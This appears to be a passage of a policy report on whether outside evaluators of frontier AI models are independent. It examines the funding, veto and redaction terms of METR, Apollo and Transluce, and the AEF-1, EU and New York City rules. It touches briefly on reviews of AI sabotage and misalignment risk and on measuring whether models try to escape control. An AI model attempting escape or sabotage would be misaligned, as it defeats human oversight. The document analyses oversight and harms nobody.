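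Evaluators may share donors without anyone having planned it, since few donors care about testing advanced AI and those few would naturally support many of the same groups. But when two evaluators both report favourably, their agreement is weaker evidence if they depend on the same donor.

The map shows only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss any ties they don't disclose. Its 68% figure counts a short automated test the same as a three-month investigation. Developers also choose which evaluations to cite, so a card that mentions only the outside tests that went well would look the same on the map as one that mentions them all.

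### METR takes donations and Apollo charges fees

METR and Apollo Research both evaluate the most advanced models, but they disagree about whether developers should pay them.

METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR says it relies on independent funding because this lets it pursue the research it thinks most promising and helps keep that research accurate.

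METR's rule about employees is stricter than the practice of Transluce, which has accepted such donations. But as worded, the rule doesn't cover an outside investor or a former employee who owns the same shares.

METR accepts free tokens from developers. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so millions of dollars' worth of them is effectively a payment. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for, as well as for testing the donor's models. Tokens used only to test the donor's models would be more like a car that a manufacturer lends to a safety tester. Gyges is right that the tokens give METR a financial stake, though a smaller one than a fee that pays staff salaries would.

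Apollo Research asks for market-rate fees because it wants evaluation to become a self-supporting industry, like larger and older ones, and thinks evaluators deserve fair pay. It says this arrangement should last until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms.

Apollo tries to limit the resulting conflicts of interest with several rules. Besides refusing contingent fees, it turns down grants and investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without that rule, a developer could pay a modest fee for the evaluation and add a generous grant for something else. Apollo also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its results.

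Recusal works when the stake belongs to one person, but it can't remove Apollo's own interest in winning another contract, which everyone at the organisation shares to some extent. The published rules also don't limit the share of Apollo's income that may come from one client, whereas the accountants' ethics code caps it at 15%.

METR's model gives better protection against pressure from any single developer. If a developer broke off relations after a bad report, METR would lose access and tokens but could still pay its staff, while Apollo would lose income too. But Apollo's model doesn't depend on donors' continued interest, and it could support many more evaluators than philanthropy is likely to. A proper fee also pays for thorough work, which the low fees for audits in Gujarat didn't.

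### How developers keep control without paying

A developer that pays nothing can still keep a right to block publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after it commented. But readers can know this only about published reviews, and they might never hear of one that a developer vetoed.

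Later terms are better. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analyses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

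Redactions can be reasonable, and an evaluator who has read the full text can tell the public whether they are. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it considered the general scope of the five redactions, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they hid anything that mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the five as protecting intellectual property, and METR thought those labels were appropriate.

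A developer can avoid this sort of scrutiny by leaving evidence out of the report. For a later review, Anthropic gave METR a separate confidential document with some results of its internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) used this evidence but didn't assess whether Anthropic should have made it public.

Companies can also make participation conditional. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), and any of them could have left at any point without a public note. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. The right to leave quietly probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it also means readers can't tell whether a fifth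 company joined and withdrew when it saw its results.

Whatever the terms, the developer is free to choose a different evaluator next time. Gyges points out that METR's staff know Anthropic could remove them, and that no law obliges it to let them back in. Anthropic's own policy is that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR does well on the financial part of that standard, but its most valuable work requires a developer's computers and documents, so it is bound to be operationally dependent to some degree.

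### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows what evaluators can learn from deep access and how little of the evidence may reach the public. Between August 12 and October 29, a small team examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

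Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included.

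The team's judgement also rested on evidence that the public can't see. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

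Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same reason and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is a serious one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the whole industry more dangerous, as well as lose Anthropic its lead. But Anthropic would also benefit commercially from withholding the information, and it alone decided what to remove.

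Redactions make any conflict of interest matter more. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that an unbiased evaluator would judge it correctly 90% of the time. If an unbiased evaluator confirms the claim, the reader should become 90% confident in it. If there is a 20% chance that the evaluator would have confirmed it whatever the evidence, the reader's confidence should rise only to about 77%. Readers who could see the evidence might recover some of the lost confidence by checking it themselves.

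One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time of the assessment. METR was right to disclose this, but readers still can't tell how far to discount the result, because they can't examine the redacted evidence. It would have been better to take the evaluator off the assessment, if METR had someone else who could do the work.

It also isn't obvious which answer would have helped the evaluator get the job. A high estimate makes Anthropic's models look impressive, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned that AI was increasingly building its own successors. But a high estimate also makes regulation more likely. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that report, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied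 a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That correction was mildly embarrassing to Anthropic, and METR could make it only because it had seen the private report.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes METR as "an independent monitoring group". That's a fair short description, since Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but few readers would guess from it that Anthropic had controlled the evidence.

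In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that it was too soon to talk about outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to confirm or refute. If the methods are unsettled, other researchers need to see the evidence to argue about which methods are sound, and several evaluators with excellent access but no right to publish would be a poor substitute for that wider scrutiny.

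### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The programme OpenAI announced on November 16 is narrower. The table compares two of its agreements with the terms of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
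| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Payment | None, though METR uses free tokens | Apollo generally charges market rates | None, though OpenAI covers computing |
| Access | Anthropic could decline requests | Open discussion only with approved employees | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on further requests |
| Possible redactions | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
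| Other limits on publication | None disclosed | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether important findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions or refused confirmations affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

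Apollo Research considers the right to explain the limits of its work essential to the deal. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful, but a company can nearly always find another reason to call embarrassing evidence confidential. Apollo could then tell readers that something important was missing but could not describe it.

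The rule on employees' statements could matter even more. For example, Apollo can publish an engineer's claim that a manager ignored a warning only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a good deal of control over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo is allowed to report the refusal.

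Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although these may be its most capable and can do damage inside the company before any release. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee can also hear complaints about access and redactions. Sending it the full findings partly addresses the problem of hidden evidence, because someone besides OpenAI's managers will see what they removed. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, so sceptics may want a regulator to see the full findings too. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for evaluators that has gaps.

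Critics focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks evaluators need to interview employees because employees can tell them what they are missing. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint will probably say less if the company knows about the conversation.

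Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety, so he may not be neutral. But Transluce, which agreed to the terms, also says its access isn't comparable to employee-like access.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there is a process for getting OpenAI's statement on things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is valuable and voluntary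 but falls short of what Altman promised.

Transluce will be writing its first report while the terms of its planned follow-up are still open, so the hope of being invited back is an unusually clear source of pressure here. Agreeing on a fixed schedule of future access before the first report would remove much of that pressure.

Goodfire's position is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to monitor and debug training. If Goodfire is too lenient, OpenAI will be the first to suffer. Anthropic's earlier investment in Goodfire therefore raises a concern closer to the one that drove Google away from Scale AI, that a rival's business partner will learn confidential details. There is no public evidence that Goodfire has passed anything to Anthropic. Outsiders should still be careful about counting Goodfire's published findings as an independent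 check on OpenAI, because Goodfire works much like a contractor.

### Do evaluators that need access still criticise?

Some of METR's reviews of Anthropic were fairly mild, as one would expect if dependence on access made evaluators compliant. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's sabotage report generally represented its evidence clearly.

METR's May 2026 review was much harsher. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey had too few participants, vague response options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked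 the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

METR added that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published one review of the original and another of the expected revision. It recommended that readers use the review of the original, so that Anthropic couldn't make the criticism disappear by fixing the text.

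The October review was no less critical. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto this review but let METR publish it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

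These reviews are good evidence that evaluators who depend on developers for access don't always approve what they see. METR publicly criticised Anthropic and then received more access, so the company hasn't visibly punished it for the criticism. Other evaluators may now worry less about the consequences of a critical report.

The evidence doesn't rule out a subtler bias. In May, October and November, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would do this if the risk was low and the argument for it weak, but an evaluator anxious to keep both its reputation and its access might do the same. Criticism of a survey would harm a company far less than a verdict that its latest model was too dangerous to use, which METR hasn't yet published in these reviews.

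The record also comes mostly from one evaluator, METR, and one developer, Anthropic. Anthropic may be unusually tolerant, and METR can more easily take risks than an evaluator that depends on fees, because it can pay its staff without developers' money.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still receive some of it through a donor. Gyges describes how this may have happened with METR. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main donors are investors in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off. METR seems to have mostly ended that connection, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but says this can't be proved.

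In a hostile post on X, Bass (2026) claims that METR depends on the growth of Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, the foundation of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz. Bass puts the shares' value at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025, a figure that may be wrong. Bass also says METR is on Anthropic's payroll, which conflicts with METR's account of its funding. METR doesn't name Good Ventures among its supporters, though its list isn't complete.

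Even if the figure is correct, the direct effect on an evaluator's budget would be small, and a weak reason to mislead the public. If a critical report cut Anthropic's share price by 2%, the foundation's holding would lose $154 million. If the foundation gives away 5% of its assets a year, its annual giving would fall by $7.7 million across all the groups it supports. An evaluator that received 1% of those grants would lose $77,000 a year.

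But the donor would have lost $154 million and might hold it against the evaluator. The donor's goals therefore matter more than the share price. A donor who gave money to uncover dangers might welcome the report despite the loss, but one who had come to see Anthropic as the most responsible developer might not. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having many donors and long grants without conditions, and pooled funding could reduce it further.

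### People who move between companies, funders and evaluators

Staff, as well as money, connect these organisations. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, who has worked as a policy adviser at OpenAI and as AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Gyges adds that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and that several prominent METR employees once held senior roles at Coefficient.

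These careers raise different concerns. Someone who hopes to leave an evaluator for a job at a developer has a reason to please the developer now. The credit analysts who inflated the ratings of companies they later joined had the same reason. Someone who has already left a developer may have no money at stake and may know where its problems are. A move from a funder to an evaluator is little evidence of a tie to any developer, but the evaluator may learn informally what the funder hopes to hear. When the same people advise several evaluators, those evaluators are likely to share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

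Gyges also thinks METR, which has told the press it has about 35 staff, is far too small to check a company with thousands of employees. A small staff makes recusal harder too. If only three people at an evaluator understand a certain method and one is discussing a job with the developer, recusing that person removes a third of the evaluator's expertise in that method.

### Money for warnings

The second half of Bass's complaint about Anthropic and METR suggests the opposite bias. Bass argues that the same donors support groups that warn of AI catastrophe, and that these warnings attract more money and make Anthropic's products seem powerful. On this view, METR has a financial reason to exaggerate danger, and Anthropic has little reason to mind.

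An organisation founded to prevent loss of control over AI would find it hard to raise money if it kept finding nothing to worry about. Such an organisation also tends to hire people who are already worried. An evaluator may therefore be too lenient towards the developer it works with and too alarmed about AI in general. For example, it might describe the whole industry as dangerous while accepting one company's excuses for a particular failure.

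The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit a strong bias towards alarm, though. METR agreed three times that the catastrophic risks Anthropic had assessed were low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, who is on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who wanted an alarming answer would probably have predicted one. This is modest evidence, because an evaluator who starts out sceptical can still be tempted to overweight a surprising result.

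### The charge of manufactured independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter asking developers to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman examined the members' own ties and found a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies had the same ties to a group called "Cleaner Futures", and suggests that the evaluators may have manufactured only the appearance of independence.

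Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees of AI companies have sold theirs or changed their minds. Both facts would matter when judging an individual. A former employee with no shares left has lost the most obvious financial reason to favour the company. Moving shares to a charity removes less of the conflict, and the same is true for safety staff who plan to give theirs away. Bak-Coleman answers that he is concerned with the structure as a whole and whether the public can trust it, rather than with anyone's intentions.

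AI companies and safety officials have also defended such ties by pointing out that the field is small. METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports.

Bak-Coleman makes a strong case that these evaluators lack independence in appearance. Many reasonable people who knew about all these ties would trust an assessment materially less, which is METR's own test. The evidence that the evaluators lack independence in fact is much weaker. His diagrams, which he says are far from exhaustive, show who is connected to whom, but not that anyone changed a finding. The comparison with oil companies also leaves out that many of these donors fund evaluators because they fear what AI companies are doing, including the ones they have invested in.

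Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. The firm would have its own financial stake, since METR would be paying it, but it would have less reason than METR's staff to assume that the staff's friendships and former employers don't matter.

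## What do present rules demand of AI evaluators?

Most present rules let the company under review choose and pay its evaluator, and they rely more on disclosing conflicts of interest than on forbidding them. AI evaluators have written their own detailed standard, but it is voluntary. The European Union has the strictest binding rules, which cover large online platforms. New York City barely enforces its rule on hiring software, and the United States has no federal law on who may evaluate an advanced AI model.

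### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations, in December 2025. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, and METR staff contributed to the standard, so organisations that apply its conflict-of-interest rules to themselves helped write them. They know the practical problems well, but they have a reason to avoid any rule that would disqualify their own staff or donors.

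AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main conditions. Evaluators need enough access, computing power and time to test the model thoroughly, and they must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. At a minimum, they should be able to send the model any questions they like, and ideally also examine its internal workings.

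Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", so a developer couldn't set up a subsidiary to test its models and call the results independent.

Present rules deal with payment mainly by requiring evaluators to disclose it. Brundage and colleagues include financial dependence among the conflicts that evaluators must disclose. An evaluator that earned 60% of its income from one developer could presumably comply by disclosing this, unless the dependence amounted to financial control. The accountants' ethics code would eventually require an auditor to give up such a client.

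Section 2.4(3) treats equity the same way. For example, an evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it. The standard also covers shares that a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant holds directly. Brundage and colleagues are stricter, recommending that lead auditors hold no direct equity.

Section 2.4(5) requires evaluators to state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Section 2.4 also imposes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.

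### What AEF-1 leaves out

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's independence in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. On December 3, he responded with a list of gaps, illustrated by an invented case. A brother and sister found an AI developer with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the developer, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report, partly because he fears he would otherwise never be hired or invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific prompt on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

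He seems right about the specific prompts, but the general duty to disclose potential conflicts would cover most of this story. However, that duty relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, which people tend to do badly, so a specific question is likely to work better than an open one.

The gap on employment is the clearest. The word "simultaneously" excludes a job that ended last month, a finished consulting contract and an offer the evaluator hasn't accepted. METR went beyond the checklist by disclosing one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. But Bak-Coleman found past ties that the checklist missed. Luke Hewitt, for example, consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that this affected the findings, but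 readers would probably want to know.

Scientific journals usually have a look-back period for such ties. PNAS, for instance, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. A similar rule in AEF-1 would have covered Hewitt's consulting and the former OpenAI employee whose old job METR left off its checklist.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that cooling-off periods restrict people's careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit, and that excluding everyone with earlier ties to a developer would probably be impractical and undesirable. These are good arguments against long bans, but not against disclosure, which requires only a sentence or two from an evaluator.

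Bak-Coleman is also right about competitors. Section 2.2 concerns control by the developer under test, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaching that section. If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them when assessing OpenAI but would let the assessment go ahead. Two American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose drug competes with one being considered may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

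The provisions on family focus on people likely to share the evaluator's finances. Evaluators aren't specifically asked about shares held by a sister or father, whereas the SEC's rules for auditors limit what parents and siblings may own. Friendship is harder to regulate because no form could list every friend, and readers couldn't easily tell which friendships mattered. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) acknowledges that political and ideological conflicts are also harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

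The hope of future access is even harder to address in a standard that covers one evaluation at a time. A developer could grant everything that AEF-1 requires, and the evaluator might still soften its report in order to be invited back. Adan and colleagues include protection from this pressure in their definition of independence. They think evaluators should be able to test a model harshly without risking their access, and to continue their work as new models come out.

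They applied this definition to twelve African evaluation projects. When researchers designed the tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding and model access the tests relied on, they had partial independence at most. This result follows partly from the definition, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. But it also fits METR, which writes its own analysis and needs Anthropic's permission to return.

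Finally, Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 doesn't cover a donor's shares, because they don't belong to the evaluator or give the developer control over it. The general duty might cover them, but only if the evaluator believes they could affect its judgement. Evaluators can disclose this kind of information, as Transluce already does by reporting how much of its revenue comes from Anthropic employees.

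The Forum doesn't seem to have replied publicly yet. Bak-Coleman complains, among other things, that AEF-1's 39 references are almost all about AI and omit the large literature on conflicts of interest. That would help explain why the 19-page standard lacks a look-back period, which is routine in medical journals.

### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other company leaders called for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers. More than 200 people have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, which would gain work if developers followed the letter's advice.

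The first of its five conditions is that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". AI companies shouldn't own or govern them or have other significant business ties to them. Evaluators shouldn't accept any reward that depends on their findings, though a flat fee for the evaluation is acceptable. They should also have full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest.

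This condition partly closes the gap on competitors, because it rules out ownership by any frontier AI company, not just the one under test. But few people would say a company owns a firm after buying a small share of it, so Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would probably be allowed. The letter also gives no figure for how much other business is "significant".

The second condition is that developers bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. The third is transparency, which means evaluators should be able to talk freely to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The developer would have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, personal privacy, security or public safety. The fourth is protection for evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and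 the loss of funding. The fifth is access equal to that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The agreements of autumn 2026 fall short of these conditions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, a much broader right than the letter allows. Anthropic's stated aim, to avoid helping other developers speed up their research, might still qualify as protecting intellectual property or public safety. OpenAI's ban on Transluce publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally is harder to reconcile with the letter. Apollo could talk openly only with approved employees, which is also well below the access the letter describes.

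The protection from retaliation comes closest to addressing future access. Everyone would see a developer sue an evaluator over a harsh report, but a developer that invited someone else the next year could say it wanted different expertise, and the letter already encourages developers to use several evaluators.

### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has binding rules on conflicts of interest, though it regulates online services rather than AI models. It requires audits of platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check, among other things, whether a platform has properly assessed the risks of its recommendation algorithms. The audit can also cover a chatbot built into a large platform.

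Under Article 37, the platform must undergo an audit at least once a year "at their own expense", and it chooses the auditor. The auditor must be independent of the platform and have no conflicts of interest with it. The article adds three specific rules:

- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
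- The same organisation may not audit the platform for more than ten consecutive years.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

The 12-month wait after the audit makes it harder for a platform to reward a lenient auditor with a consulting contract. But the wait covers only services related to the audit, so a firm could still earn far more from the platform by advising it on tax or computer systems. Article 37 also sets no limit on how much of the auditor's income may come from one platform. It doesn't mention shares or job offers, so only the general ban on conflicts of interest covers them.

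The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 adds that the platform must verify that its chosen auditor meets the independence requirements. This is a weak safeguard because the platform may prefer an auditor that doesn't. The rules on the audit opinion are stronger. Auditors need enough evidence for a "reasonable level of assurance", a term from financial auditing for high but not absolute confidence. If they reach a negative conclusion about any of the platform's duties, the overall opinion must be negative, however well the platform met the others.

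If the opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The platform may remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator get the full text and can examine what was removed. METR, by contrast, had to ask readers to trust its judgement about evidence they couldn't see.

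A platform that breaches the act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. The Commission imposed its first fine under the act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for matters that included misleading verification badges but not a bad audit. The Commission can also fine an auditor up to 1% of turnover for supplying incorrect information when answering its questions. But the act sets no fine for an auditor that was merely too generous, and a financial stake is more likely to lead to generosity than to incorrect answers.

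### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test such models. The code counts evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer and are free from its control over their conclusions. This is stricter than AEF-1, which treats financial dependence as something to disclose. But the code doesn't specify how much money creates dependence. A developer could argue that an evaluator with many clients doesn't depend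 on any one fee, and a critic could reply that any evaluator who needs the developer's computers depends on it operationally.

The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer can't find anyone suitable after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. Both exceptions are understandable, since there are few qualified evaluators and testing every small update would waste their time. However, the developer makes the first judgement about whether either exception applies, and it has a commercial reason to decide that one does.

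The developer must send its reports from outside evaluators to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must explain why. These rules make it harder to suppress an unwelcome report, although the AI Office can't ask about an evaluation it doesn't know about. Evaluators should keep control over the publication of their findings.

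Who should pay for independent assessments is unsettled. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that demand for them is growing without a suitable way to fund them, and that donations have been too unpredictable to meet that demand. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what qualifications and independence to require of evaluators.

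The Commission may also evaluate models itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Under Article 68 of the act, those experts must be independent of "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models. A tie to a competitor would therefore matter as much as a tie to the developer under review. Because the Commission appoints the experts, the developer can't pick a lenient one.

These experts may get unusually deep access. The act mentions only access through software interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Commission's draft rules of 2026 add the model's weights and the systems it runs on. The Future of Life Institute, which commented on the draft in April, thought spelling this out would reduce the risk of long legal disputes over what the Commission may see.

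Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaching the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is voluntary, so breaching it is not grounds for a fine on its own.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little an audit requirement can achieve when hardly anyone enforces it. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed an independent bias audit before using certain software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary.

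The auditor mainly compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using software with a very low one, though other laws against discrimination still apply. This calculation leaves less room for bias than a judgement that a model is safe. The choice of data could still matter, because the audit may use records from other employers or, if there are too few real records, test data.

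The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines independence more concretely than the EU code does. The auditor must never have helped to use, develop or distribute the software. During the audit, it cannot have an employment relationship with the employer or the software's vendor, or a "direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in either. The rule has the same gap as AEF-1, because someone who left the vendor the day before the audit could take part if they hadn't worked on the software. It also doesn't prevent the employer or vendor from choosing and paying the auditor.

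In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Some employers without a report may still have been obeying the law. The law covers only software that replaces human judgement or greatly influences it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or concluded that it didn't apply.

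The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers complied. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

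If all 17 were real violations, the department detected about 6% of them even when it was looking for them. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed $170,000 to deter an employer that cared only about money and could save $10,000 by skipping the audit. The law allows a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts separately, so the total could become large, but only if the city detected the violations.

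### The White House accord

In an accord that the White House released on September 29, 2026, AI developers promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the company's response.

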